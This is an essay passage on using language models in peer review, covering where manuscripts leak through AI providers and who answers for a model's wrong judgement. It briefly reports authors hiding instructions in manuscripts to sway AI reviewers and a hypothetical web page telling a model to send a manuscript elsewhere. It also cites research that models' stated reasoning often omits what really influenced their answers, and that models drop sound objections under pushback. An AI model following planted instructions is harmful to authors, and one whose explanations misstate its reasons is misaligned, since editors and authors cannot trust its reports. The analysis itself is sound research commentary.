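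Researchers get credit mainly for being first. A rival who learns from a manuscript which approach worked can skip the failed attempts and may publish sooner. In most countries, inventors also can't patent something that was already public when they applied. The United States gives inventors a year to apply after their own disclosure, but European law generally gives them no such period. Telling someone about an invention in confidence doesn't normally make it public, but it is less clear how a patent office would treat entering it into a chat service whose staff may read the text.

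Confidentiality also protects people who didn't write the paper. A case report may describe a patient whose disease is so rare that relatives or colleagues could recognise them, and supplementary files may contain interview transcripts or individual health records. Clinical trial results can move a company's share price, so early access gives some investors an unfair advantage. Authors can waive confidentiality for themselves but not for patients or investors.

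### Disclosure to the provider

A reviewer who pastes a manuscript into a chat service gives a copy to a company that neither the author nor the journal chose. This may breach the duty of confidentiality even if the company deletes the text a minute later. The practice is probably common. *LLM tool use in manuscript review* (Day, Xhabija and Gopalan, 2026) cites a survey of more than 1,600 researchers, over half of whom reported using LLM tools for review tasks in 2025. Some of these researchers may have used approved tools or given the model only their own notes.

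Few people call it a breach when journals entrust manuscripts to the outside companies that run their email and submission systems. The journal chose those companies, has contracts with them and doesn't expect their staff to read the papers. Consumer chat services work on different terms. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* asks users not to enter confidential information that they wouldn't want a human reviewer to see, and to upload only content they have permission to use. OpenAI gives ChatGPT users a similar warning about sensitive information. A peer reviewer who uploads a manuscript to one of these services without permission ignores the provider's advice as well as the journal's.

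In *Use of AI by Reviewers*, the ICMJE warns that confidentiality may prohibit uploading a manuscript to a service that can't assure it, unless the journal explicitly permits the upload. This wording doesn't rule out services with better protection. Day and colleagues note that institutional subscriptions may offer contractual protection. However, a university's contract protects the university, and the journal and the author usually can't enforce it.

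### What providers keep and who can read it

Retention means that a provider keeps submitted text on its computers after the model has answered. The table summarises the current consumer terms of three main providers. Its sources are the help pages of OpenAI and Google, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, and OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*.

| | ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Gemini (Google) | Claude (Anthropic) |
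|---|---|---|---|
| Does the company train on chats? | It may, unless the user opts out | Yes, if the "Keep Activity" setting is on | Only if the user allows it |
| What happens when the user deletes a chat? | Deletion within 30 days, with exceptions | Chats that human reviewers have seen stay for up to three years | Deletion within 30 days, with exceptions |
| What happens when the user rates a reply? | The whole conversation may go into training, even if the user has opted out | Google may keep the feedback and related chats for up to three years | Anthropic keeps the related data for five years |

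Even if a reviewer has turned training off, clicking "thumbs up" on a review written by ChatGPT could allow the conversation, including the manuscript, to be used for training.

Private modes reduce retention but don't eliminate it. OpenAI may keep a temporary chat for up to 30 days, and Google keeps one for 72 hours. Google may also use human reviewers for temporary chats to protect its users and the public. OpenAI's staff and contractors may read ordinary chats to investigate abuse, provide support, handle legal matters or, unless the user has opted out, improve the models. If a user allows training, Anthropic may keep the chats in de-identified form for up to five years.

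De-identification protects the person using the service, in this case the reviewer. Removing the reviewer's name and account from a chat doesn't conceal whose research is in the attached file. The title page may name the authors, and a specialist may recognise the project without it.

A manuscript's subject may also lead to longer storage. Anthropic keeps a chat for up to two years if its automated systems flag it as breaching the usage policy. Those systems could mistakenly flag a manuscript about a dangerous virus or a software vulnerability. Nobody appears to have published figures on how often this happens to research papers.

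Business terms are much stricter. OpenAI does not train on text from its business and university products, or from the interface that software developers use (the API), unless the customer agrees. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* states that the company deletes API text within 30 days, except where a contract, its usage policy or the law requires otherwise. Google has separate terms for work and school accounts. The risk to a manuscript's authors can therefore depend on which account a reviewer uses, even when the model is the same.

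Even business terms can change quickly. Some customers have zero data retention agreements, under which the provider keeps no prompts or replies after processing them. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* explains that in June 2026 the company began keeping all text from its most capable models for 30 days, even for customers with such an agreement, because some attacks become visible only across many requests. Anthropic employees could read a conversation only if a system flagged potential serious harm or the customer asked in writing.

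*While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* (Forlini, 2026) reports that many businesses objected strongly. In September Anthropic announced a replacement that lets customers store the text in their own cloud accounts (*Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, 2026). In late November, *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that enterprise customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers. That summer, before these changes, a journal that had promised its authors zero retention could have kept using an older model, but could not have moved to the most capable ones without breaking its promise.

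### Court orders to keep or hand over chats

A court can override a provider's promise to delete text. In May 2025 Ona Wang, a federal magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. The New York Times and other news organisations were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and the judge wanted to know whether deleted chats contained a disproportionate share of the evidence. A reviewer who uploaded a manuscript that summer and deleted the chat the same day might reasonably have thought that the text would soon be gone, but OpenAI may have had to keep it.

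OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) states that the company's obligation to keep new consumer and API content ended on 26 September 2025. MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025) reports that OpenAI continued to preserve data it already held, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom.

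National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports that in January 2026 a district judge upheld orders requiring OpenAI to give the other side a sample of 20 million de-identified ChatGPT logs. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists the safeguards the court relied on: a sample much smaller than the full tens of billions of logs, de-identification, and a protective order limiting the parties' use of the material. In March, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026), Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs of the model's output. Output can be sensitive even without the original file, because a review normally begins by summarising the paper.

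Nobody outside the case can tell whether these logs include manuscripts. If OpenAI held 20 billion logs and 10,000 of them contained an unpublished paper, a random sample of 20 million would include about ten of those 10,000. The readers would probably be lawyers and their experts, supervised by a court, so theft of an idea is improbable. But the authors would still have lost a protection that journals are supposed to give them. The ICMJE asks editors to do their best not to hand over manuscripts even under subpoena, but an editor can't resist an order addressed to OpenAI, and may never learn that it covers a reviewer's chat.

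### Training and memorisation

Training on a manuscript would reveal it only if the model memorised it, meaning that it stored passages in a form it could later reproduce, and somebody entered a prompt that brought them out. The consumer terms above allow the training. Research on memorisation and prompting suggests that a model is unlikely to reproduce a text word for word if it has seen it only once.

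Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2021), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, showed that a model's training text can in principle be recovered from its output. They had GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, generate a large amount of text, then checked 1,800 passages that looked memorized against its training data. More than 600 were exact copies, some containing people's names and contact details. Some came from a single document, but the model may still have seen them many times, because a passage can repeat within a document.

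Models are much more likely to reproduce text that is repeated in their training data. *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks* (Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel, 2022) found that models generated a passage that appeared ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one that appeared once. *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yang and Potts, 2024) found that a model needed many repetitions to memorise passages inserted into its training data. Text that seemed to have been memorised after one exposure was often text that a model could have predicted anyway, such as a standard template.

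However, a manuscript may enter the training data more than once. Several reviewers may upload it, its authors may have used a chatbot to polish earlier drafts, and reviewers at another journal may upload it again after a rejection. Kandpal and colleagues found that models reproduced a text 10³, or 1,000, times as often when the training data contained ten times as many copies. If this cubic relationship held for smaller numbers, models would reproduce a text with four copies 4³, or 64, times as often as a text with one. Models reproduce single-copy texts so rarely that the risk may still be small, and developers commonly remove duplicates before training.

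These experiments don't show how likely a manuscript uploaded to one of today's chat services is to leak. Larger models generally memorise more, and most of the research used models much smaller than current ones. Providers also don't disclose which conversations they select for training. A model could also reveal a paper's main finding, such as that a treatment worked, in a single reworded sentence, and a search for matching passages would miss it.

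Authors whose papers are accepted quickly face less danger, because their papers may already be public by the time a provider trains and releases a new model. A rejected paper may stay unpublished for a year or more while its authors try other venues, so they have more to lose. Changing the settings later doesn't help them much, since Anthropic says that data already used in training remains in the finished models.

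### Search queries that reveal the idea

A model with web access can disclose part of a paper while it is still writing the review. It searches for earlier work to judge whether a result is new, and a useful query has to describe the result. For example, if a manuscript reports that a known blood-pressure drug slows a rare cancer, a search for the drug and the cancer together reveals the central idea.

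Reviewing systems do send such queries. *Artificial Intelligence in Scholarly Peer Review* (Bozkurt, 2026) describes how the Stanford Agentic Reviewer generates several queries about a paper and searches for related preprints through Tavily, an outside search service. The tool's developers intend it for authors checking their own work and strongly discourage reviewers from using it to get around conference rules. The official system at AAAI-26 also searched the web. A model may run a dozen searches for one review, as King and Worthington's did, and together these could reveal much more than any one of them.

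There is no public evidence that anyone has used these queries to steal an idea. A search company handles so many requests that one about a drug and a cancer wouldn't stand out as coming from an unpublished manuscript. The risk grows if the queries contain the paper's exact title or unusual phrases, or if the company receives all of a conference's queries through one account and knows what they are for.

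Other connected services create similar problems. Google warns that Gemini's more autonomous features may share data with third parties unexpectedly, and Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* adds details about what Claude shares when a user connects an outside service. A malicious web page could also contain hidden instructions for a model to send the manuscript elsewhere. Authors have already hidden instructions in manuscripts to get favourable reviews, but this more serious attack remains hypothetical in peer review.

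### Theft, accidents and bankruptcy

Unauthorized people can gain access to any stored text. In October 2026, eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* reported that AI agents run by the security startup Cathedral had entered some of Anthropic's systems through third-party software in less than 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed that the intrusion had exposed some customers' contact and account details, but said it had not exposed conversations and that Cathedral had overstated the risk. The incident is evidence that outsiders can get into a leading AI company's business systems, but not that they have obtained chats or the manuscripts in them.

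Software faults in chat services can also expose unpublished work. In March 2023 OpenAI temporarily shut down ChatGPT after a bug let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. A title such as "Review of a trial of drug X for disease Y" would have been enough to break an embargo.

Stored conversations may also change owners. If a small company that sells reviewing tools went bankrupt, its stored manuscripts might be among its more valuable assets, and the buyer might be a publisher, a data company or a competitor of some authors.

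Stored manuscripts can be sold along with the company that holds them, so a journal's contract should require the company to delete them if it fails or changes owners. This risk doesn't arise if the company never stores the text.

### Why a leak would be hard to detect

An author usually doesn't know who reviewed the paper, let alone whether a reviewer used a chatbot, which one, or how it was set up. Only the chatbot's provider can see its logs, and the provider has no reason to search them for someone else's manuscript. If the text leaked through training, it would appear in a stranger's private conversation with the model, and the stranger would probably take it for the model's own suggestion.

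An author who sees a suspiciously similar paper will struggle to prove that a model leaked the work. Researchers often reach the same result independently, especially in crowded fields. The idea might also have spread through a conference talk, a grant application, a human reviewer or a co-author's own use of a chatbot. Once the original paper is public, a model that reproduces its content may have learned it from the published version.

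The lack of confirmed cases is therefore only weak evidence that leaks are rare. But it is evidence against the worst case, in which models regularly reproduce long passages from other people's confidential papers, because many users and researchers would have had a chance to notice.

A publisher could test whether manuscripts leak through model training. It could write dummy manuscripts containing invented but distinctive findings, upload them under ordinary consumer terms and check whether later models can complete the key sentences. It could run the same check on similar manuscripts that nobody uploaded, to see how often a model guesses correctly. The test would take months and would not detect leaks through staff access, theft or search queries.

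### Which remedies close which routes

A journal can run a model on its own machines, sign a contract that bars the provider from keeping manuscripts or training on them, or ask authors for consent. These remedies address different ways a manuscript can leak, as the table shows.

| Route | Model on the journal's machines | Contract barring retention and training | Authors' consent |
|---|---|---|---|
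| Disclosure to a provider | Closed | Remains, under agreed terms | Authorised by the authors |
| Retention and staff access | Moves to the journal | Mostly closed | Open |
| Court orders | Move to the journal, which can object | Mostly closed | Open |
| Training and memorisation | Closed, unless the journal trains on papers | Closed if the provider complies | Open |
| Search queries | Open unless the journal disables web access | Open unless the contract covers search | Open |
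| Theft or accident | Depends on the journal's security | Reduced, since less text is stored | Open |

Running a model locally gives the strongest protection against an outside provider, because the journal then decides what leaves its network. In *How should the advancement of large language models affect the practice of science?* (Binz, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025), one of four groups of contributors proposes locally hosted open models as the solution to the confidentiality problem in peer review.

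A journal that runs an open model on its own computers also has to secure the system. Forlini reports that open models require more technical expertise and may lack some of the capabilities of leading commercial products. A small journal with one part-time administrator could well be easier to break into than a large AI company. A weaker model may also miss more errors in the papers, so authors could gain secrecy but get worse judgements. Disabling web access can also protect secrecy, but it makes the model less able to judge whether a result is new. The journal could instead keep a searchable copy of the published literature on its own computers.

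Contracts let a journal use the strongest commercial models. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes an agreement under which the company keeps no prompts or replies after processing them, except images flagged as possible child abuse material, which the law requires it to report. OpenAI is also introducing automated safety checks across related requests. For these checks, customers with zero retention store the text on infrastructure they control, and OpenAI sees only each alert's category and severity. The journal then has to protect its stored copy and eventually delete it.

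OpenAI tells developers that some features may still store data when its "zero retention" setting is on, and it reserves the right to make particular models ineligible for it. A journal therefore has to check whether the setting covers the exact model and features its system uses, and check again after each change. It also has to take the provider's word for what happens on the provider's computers. Day and colleagues ask whether independent auditors should certify these practices before a publisher approves a tool.

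Asking for consent respects authors' control over their work but doesn't block any of the technical routes by which it can leak. Authors have little basis for a decision unless the consent form names the provider, the retention period and any web searches. They may also agree because they need to publish and fear that refusing would delay or harm their paper. For the choice to be real, those who refuse must get an equally good human review. Day and colleagues want authors to have a right to know and, where appropriate, to object, but worry that this could become a mere checkbox.

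Researchers seem to care whether LLMs review their own work. Day and colleagues describe a machine learning conference where some people refused to let LLMs review their submissions but used LLMs, without saying so, to review other people's. They could not consent on behalf of the people whose papers they reviewed.

None of these remedies protects a manuscript if a reviewer ignores the official system and uses a personal account. Some venues and funders ban uploads or list acceptable services. Day and colleagues suggest that publishers or funders pay for approved tools, so that reviewers have less reason to use free ones. This could reduce the use of free tools, where manuscripts are most exposed, even if some reviewers still broke the rules.

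### Human reviewers leak too, and many papers are already public

A human reviewer may pose a greater risk to unpublished work than an AI company. Journals choose reviewers who work on the same problem, so the reviewers understand the idea and may gain from delaying or copying it. One reviewer for the *Annals of Internal Medicine* recommended rejecting a manuscript from the physician Michael Dansinger's team, then published it as his own work. Dansinger responded with an open letter to the reviewer, which the journal published in 2016. No comparable case involving a model is publicly known.

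Using a model can be less likely to leak a paper than human review only if the model replaces the reviewer. When a reviewer uploads the paper, the reviewer, who may be a rival, has still read it, and a company now has a copy too. A provider that handles a whole conference also holds thousands of papers at once, so a single breach could affect all their authors, whereas a dishonest reviewer can steal only a few papers.

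Preprints weaken the case for secrecy in many fields. Once a paper is online, its author has a dated public record of the idea, and giving the same text to a model reveals nothing secret. ICLR makes submissions public during review, so uploading one to a model reveals little new. The randomised trial of AI feedback on preprints raised few concerns about secrecy for the same reason.

Not every author posts a preprint. Some are waiting for a patent, some have agreed to an embargo, and others work in fields where early posting is uncommon. The public version may also leave out confidential supplementary data. A single rule for all submissions has to be strict enough for the most sensitive one, so a venue could instead set rules by what is already public, using an outside model freely for preprints and a local model, or none, for the rest.

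### What changes when no person is supervising

A careful editor might notice a patient's name in a supplementary file, or an embargo notice on the first page, and stop before sending the paper to a model. An automated system sends whatever the authors upload unless its designers anticipated the problem. A mistake in its settings also affects every submission. The AAAI-26 system reviewed a whole conference in less than a day, so a similar system with the wrong retention setting could expose every paper before anyone noticed.

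Web access needs supervision as well. Google advises users to watch Gemini's browsing closely and interrupt it if necessary, which nobody can do for thousands of papers. Designers can replace some of that attention by blocking queries that copy phrases from the manuscript, allowing searches only in approved databases, and keeping a log for later inspection. Checking the finished reviews wouldn't reveal a leak, and by then the query has already left the system.

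An unsupervised system can be more confidential than a human reviewer who uses a chatbot. If a journal runs a model on its own machines without web access, no rival or AI company sees the manuscript. A person who checks the model's judgement is another reader who could copy the idea or paste the paper into a personal chatbot account. Confidentiality alone is therefore a much better argument for controlling where the model runs and what it can send out than for requiring human supervision.

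## Who answers for a wrong judgement?

An author whose paper is wrongly rejected may be given reasons but find nobody who will answer for the decision. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* points out that these consequences can be positive or negative. A rejected author also needs somebody with the power to change the decision. Accountability for a review therefore requires someone who can explain the judgement, correct it and bear consequences for it.

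### What a model can supply

An author who asks why a model criticised a table will get an explanation at once and can keep asking questions for as long as they like, which few human reviewers would allow. But the explanation may not describe what led to the criticism.

A model will often withdraw an objection when an author points to the page that answers it, though models sometimes withdraw sound objections too if a user pushes back. Even after revising its review, the model can't reopen the decision unless the venue has given it that power.

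*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press handbook, argues that it makes sense to hold someone responsible only if praise or blame can affect them, and that today's machines lack this capacity. Being able to feel pain or pleasure isn't enough for responsibility, since nobody holds a dog responsible for knocking over a vase with its tail. A developer can retrain a faulty model and a journal can stop using it, but the model can't bear the consequences, so they fall on the developer and the journal.

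### An invented case

The following case is invented. A medical journal receives a report of a trial with 240 patients. The results table covers only 220 because 20 withdrew, as the authors explain on page 6. A reviewer uploads the paper to a review-writing tool that the publisher licenses from an AI developer. The tool drafts a review saying that 20 patients are missing without explanation and that nobody can trust the main result. The reviewer signs it without reading the paper. A second reviewer recommends minor changes, but the editor sees what looks like a fatal flaw and rejects the paper.

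The reviewer knew that the judgement was not their own, and could have prevented the mistake by turning to page 6. They had agreed to read the paper, so not knowing how often such tools go wrong is a poor excuse. The editor could ask them to defend or withdraw the objection, and could stop inviting them to review.

The editor didn't know that a model had written the review, but controlled the decision and knew that the two reviewers disagreed. An editor who rejects a paper for one specific factual fault can reasonably be expected to check that the fault exists, which here would have taken a few minutes. The author could ask the editor for reasons, a correction and a new decision. The editor has a better excuse if the publisher assigns more papers than anyone could check.

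The publisher chose the tool, set the editors' workload and decided whether authors could reply before a rejection. It could have run the tool on old submissions to measure how often it raises false alarms. Authors could ask the publisher to release its test results and offer an appeal. Only the publisher has the records to check whether the tool has falsely reported missing patients in other reviews.

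The developer knew that its model sometimes invents faults in papers, but it knew nothing about this paper and had no say in how the editor used the review. It controlled how the model was trained and what customers learned about the model's weaknesses. The publisher could ask the developer for error rates on this task, notice of new versions and fixes for problems that customers report. The developer would bear more responsibility if it had advertised the tool as fit to decide on papers, and much less if the reviewer had used an ordinary chatbot against the journal's rules.

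| | Explain the judgement | Correct it | Bear consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Gives reasons, perhaps not the real ones | Can revise the review but not the decision | No |
| Reviewer | Only after reading the paper | Can withdraw the criticism | Reputation, future invitations |
| Editor | Can explain the decision | Can reverse the decision | Reputation, the post |
| Publisher | Can explain why it chose the tool and how it tested it | Can order a new review and change the process | Reputation, submissions, money |
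| Developer | Can explain the model in general, but rarely a particular sentence | Can change later versions | Customers, possibly legal liability |

The editor can supply all three parts for this one paper. If a venue replaces the editor with a model, the publisher has to add the editor's duties to its own, or nobody will perform them.

### The argument that nobody is responsible

Some philosophers think that a machine's mistake can leave nobody to blame. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose. The operator of an ordinary machine can learn from its manual what it will do. An operator who follows the manual accepts responsibility for the results, and the manufacturer is responsible if the machine doesn't behave as the manual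 describes.

Matthias argues that learning machines break this arrangement. They change their own rules while in use, so the manufacturer can no longer predict what they will do. Nobody can inspect what a neural network has learned or, more importantly, what it has not learned. Machines that learn by trial and error have to make mistakes, so a mistake doesn't prove that anyone built the machine badly. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control to deserve the blame. Society must either give up such machines, which Matthias considers unrealistic, or accept a responsibility gap.

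Matthias rejects the obvious solution of having an expert check every result. The example is a system that diagnoses lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist. If an expert were available for every patient, nobody would need the system. A conference that is short of reviewers could make the same argument against having an expert check every judgement by a language model.

The comparison is weaker than it looks. A rural clinic may have no pathologist, but every rejected paper has an author who knows it well and can point to the relevant page. Checking one alleged error also takes far less time than reviewing a paper. Today's chat models generally don't learn while they review, because developers train them beforehand and then release new versions. They are hard to predict for other reasons, including randomness in their choice of words.

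Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, accept that there is a problem but deny that learning machines created it. In a large bureaucracy or company, many people may contribute to a bad outcome that none of them could have foreseen or prevented alone. AI involves more people and makes their work harder to understand. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish four gaps, all of which could appear in peer review:

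- A gap in culpability means that nobody deserves blame for the wrong decision.
- A gap in moral accountability means that people can't explain their own actions to each other, like a reviewer who can't say what is wrong with the paper.
- A gap in public accountability means that a public body can't explain its decisions to citizens, for example because a research funder relies on a private company's software.
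- A gap in active responsibility means that the people who build or use a system don't see it as their job to prevent harm, or lack the means to do so.

Punishing somebody would close only the gap in culpability. The author in the hypothetical case would still have no explanation, and the tool would keep making false claims about missing patients.

### The reply that whoever deploys the system is responsible

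*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that losing control doesn't free people from responsibility. Suppose a driver with epilepsy knows that a seizure is possible, drives anyway, and injures a cyclist during one. The driver couldn't control the car but is still responsible because they knowingly took the risk. Similarly, people who deploy an AI system are responsible for the kinds of mistakes they could foresee, even if they couldn't know when one would happen. They are also responsible if they didn't know about a risk but should have. According to the chapter, however, there may be no one responsible for harm that nobody could have foreseen.

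Researchers have repeatedly shown that models criticise sound papers and miss real flaws, which are the most common errors in peer review. A publisher that lets a model decide therefore can't claim that a false allegation was unforeseeable. It might have a better excuse if the model had a bias that nobody had thought to look for.

The chapter also argues that a responsibility gap need not be a disaster, because a programmer can often stop a mistake from recurring without anyone being punished. Such a fix would help later authors but not the one whose paper the journal has already rejected. Matthias notes that society uses taxes and insurance to spread the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault. Peer review has no such arrangement, so the rejected author bears all the harm. A journal could offer a prompt new review to every author whom its model misjudges, whether or not anyone is to blame.

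### When the nearest person takes the blame

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes the opposite danger, that the human operator of a highly automated system may take the blame for a failure. This protects the technology and the people behind it, as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

During the partial nuclear meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought too much water was flowing. They had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in the steam generator tank, and managers had ignored problems with the filters. Early headlines blamed human error. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot handed control to pilots who had spent most of their flying hours in aircraft that largely flew themselves. All 228 people on board died. Airbus knew about the sensor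 problem but had not yet replaced the sensors on this plane. One typical American news report mentioned this only in its second half.

Blame doesn't always fall on the operator. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine, gave patients massive overdoses while its display showed that it had delivered no dose. The technicians could learn of the overdoses only from patients' reports of pain. Elish notes that the accidents became public only after months of inquiries, when investigators had already blamed the manufacturer.

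In the invented case, it is fair to blame the reviewer, who had the paper and could have read it. It would be less fair to blame a junior editor told by the publisher to approve 200 model-written rejections in an eight-hour day. That editor would have 2.4 minutes per paper, and people tend to trust a machine's suggestion even when they have more time. The editor's signature would protect the publisher but not any authors. A venue should blame someone for missing a model's mistake only if that person had the time, information and authority to catch it. Otherwise, whoever designed the job is responsible.

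### Proposals for peer review

Hosseini and Horbach (2023), in *Fighting reviewer fatigue or amplifying bias?*, hold the model's users responsible. They recommend that reviewers disclose any use and take full responsibility for the accuracy, tone, reasoning and originality of their reports. Reviewers should state which prompts they used and when, which parts of the manuscript they entered, and which parts of the review the model affected. Editors should be equally open if they use a model to screen papers or combine reviews into a decision.

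Their own experiment shows why such records matter. In December 2022 they asked ChatGPT for a cynical review of an early preprint about Covid-19 patients in Wuhan. The result was an attack on the credibility of Chinese researchers in general. Three weeks later, the same request produced an objection to cynical reviews and a list of mild limitations. The two answers also gave different numbers of patients, 41 and 214. An editor who investigates a complaint by repeating the reviewer's prompt may therefore get a different judgement than the reviewer did. If nobody saved the original, it may be impossible to establish what the model contributed.

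Porsdam Mann, Aboy and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI and the Future of Academic Peer Review* that reviewers who use a journal-approved system remain fully accountable for their reports, and that journals and publishers should explicitly take responsibility for the accuracy and reliability of any system they build or license. In the invented case, the reviewer would be fully responsible for signing a review of an unread paper, but this wouldn't reduce the publisher's responsibility for supplying a tool that invents faults.

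These recommendations assume that a person is responsible for each review. When a model judges alone, only the publisher's responsibility remains. *What is the Role of Large Language Models in the Evolution of Astronomy Research?* (2024) rejects handing the assessment of papers and proposals to machines, partly because it is unclear who should answer when a machine misreads a proposal, whereas a person can answer for their own misreading. A venue could reduce this uncertainty by announcing in advance who answers for the model's mistakes, but this would mean little unless that person could also explain and reverse its decisions.

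### Are a model's stated reasons the real ones?

A venue could ask the model to explain a rejection. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it describes what led to the answer. An explanation can be clear, plausible and even true of the paper without being faithful.

To test whether a model's explanations are faithful, researchers influence its answer and check whether its explanation mentions the influence. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave two early chat models example questions whose correct answer was always (A), followed by a new question. The models often switched to (A) even when it was wrong, and their explanations argued for it while almost never mentioning the pattern.

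Newer models that write out their reasoning before answering are also unreliable at reporting what influenced their answers. In 2025 Anthropic researchers added hints to questions, such as a note that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer, and examined cases in which the hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. Both models are nearly two years old, and current ones may mention such hints more or less often.

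Reviews show similar signs. For example, QwQ 32B wrote that an author's university should not affect its review but still gave the paper a lower score.

The author in the invented case can refute the claim about missing patients by pointing to page 6. But if the low score came from the university's name or the paper's cautious wording, disproving the claim won't raise the score. A venue could test this by adding the explanation for the 20 patients to the results table, then running the model several times on both the original and the revised paper. If the average score stayed the same, the missing patients probably weren't the reason for the low score.

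People also give reasons that aren't their real ones. In a Swedish experiment published in 2005, researchers showed people two photographs of faces, asked which they preferred, and then secretly handed them the other one. Most didn't notice, and many then explained why they had chosen it. A human reviewer's stated reasons may be no closer to the real ones than a model's, but the reviewer has a reputation to lose, and an editor can hold them accountable for what they wrote.

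### Public accusations of error

People also use models to look for errors in published papers, and sometimes post the results before an expert has checked them. A calculation error prompted two early projects. In late 2024, news media warned that black plastic kitchen utensils contained worrying levels of flame retardants, but the error had made the level of a key chemical appear to exceed the safe limit when it was ten times lower. According to Nature's *AI tools are spotting errors in research papers* (2025), researchers quickly showed that a model could have found the error in seconds.

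One of the resulting projects, the open-source Black Spatula Project, had by then analysed about 500 papers. heise online's *No more calculation errors?* puts the cost at between 15 cents and several dollars per paper, and the project's false alarm rate at about 10%. The other project, YesNoError, listed flagged papers on its website, often before anyone had verified the errors. The research-integrity specialist Nick Brown checked 40 of these flagged papers and found that 14 (35%) were false alarms. Academica's *How AI tools are being used to identify errors in research papers* reports that some researchers worried about damage to authors' reputations.

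In November 2026 an X user reported, in a widely shared post, finding nearly 1,000 major errors in astrophysics papers with Claude Opus 5.5. Durrett (2026) examined the claim with the astrophysicist Paul Torrey in *In defense of astrophysics*. The project had screened about 50,000 papers, but only for problems such as plagiarism and retractions, and this screening found very little. The 872 "major errors" came from 659 papers that the project had checked in more detail.

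The first alleged error on the list concerned a 2015 paper on galaxies, which reported that simulations matched observations. Torrey thought this wording was perhaps generous but supported by evidence. The model's proposed correction was barely readable and gave too much weight to a calibration that specialists generally avoid. Torrey examined only a few of the allegations, so the overall rate of false ones is unknown. If 10% were false, there would be about 87, and if 35% were, about 305.

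*Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* (Castillo-Ramirez, 2026) reports much better results. Castillo-Ramirez, a mathematician, used AI to check a few dozen published papers in familiar research areas. It flagged mistakes in five, including one that Castillo-Ramirez had co-written, and all five were real. Five flags are too few to show that the method is reliable, because a tool whose flags are wrong 35% of the time would still be right five times in a row about 12% of the time (0.65⁵). But an expert checked every flag before making any public, which protected the authors whatever the tool's error rate.

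An author who faces a false accusation can post a reply, ask the website's owner to remove the entry, or ask the journal to confirm that it sees no error. Neither the owner nor the journal has to agree, and a correction may reach fewer readers than the accusation did. Suing for defamation is slow and expensive, and courts in many countries give scientific criticism strong protection. Nature's *AI agents are checking the scientific literature* (2026) reports that AI agents now also find faults in papers that are decades old. Some of their authors can no longer reply. Anyone who posts such accusations could have an expert confirm each error first, give the authors time to respond, and publish the response next to the accusation.

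### Making judgements open to challenge

A judgement is contestable if the author can challenge it and someone with the power to change it will reconsider it. Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026), in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, make this part of a wider proposal. They argue that nobody can fully verify a review at the time of the decision. A reader can check fairly reliably whether a paper leaves out required information, but can only partly check whether it is correct, and there is no reliable standard for its novelty or importance. Better reviewers and better models can't remove this uncertainty. Wang, Spinde and colleagues would therefore limit the influence of any judgement that nobody has checked, whether it came from a person or a model. They propose four principles:

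- Whoever writes the criticism should not be the one who turns it into a score or recommendation.
- Someone else should check an important judgement before it can influence the decision. This is a check of the judgement and not a second full review. It covers whether the evidence supports the criticism, whether the reviewer understood the paper, and whether the problem is serious enough to affect the outcome.
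- Authors should be able to challenge a judgement, and a successful challenge should be able to change the score or remove the criticism from the reasons for the decision.
- If a judgement influenced a decision and later proves to be poorly supported, the record should show both the judgement and its correction.

In the invented case, someone checking the evidence would have turned to page 6 before the editor saw the criticism. A record of the mistake would also have helped the publisher notice if the tool repeated it.

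Wang, Spinde and colleagues tried their approach on one borderline submission. ChatGPT-5.1 wrote a critique without a score, and four people recorded where they agreed with it, where they disagreed and what it had left out. All four found this easier than ordinary reviewing. But only two are reported to have consulted the manuscript, and someone who checks a critique without opening the paper would not find the explanation on page 6.

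An appeal that disputes a specific factual claim is quick to check. Suppose a venue uses a model to reject 10,000 papers, and authors appeal a fifth of the rejections, each time disputing one such claim. At 20 minutes per claim, the checks would take about 670 hours. Having humans review all 10,000 papers once, at four hours each, would take 40,000 hours. Disputes about novelty or importance would take longer to check and be harder to settle, because the author can't refute the judgement by pointing to a page.

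Neither Agents4Science nor the first phase of AAAI-26 let authors answer a model's criticism before a rejection. Sending an appeal to the same model would not help much, since it might repeat the mistake.

### Does European law give authors a right to challenge a model?

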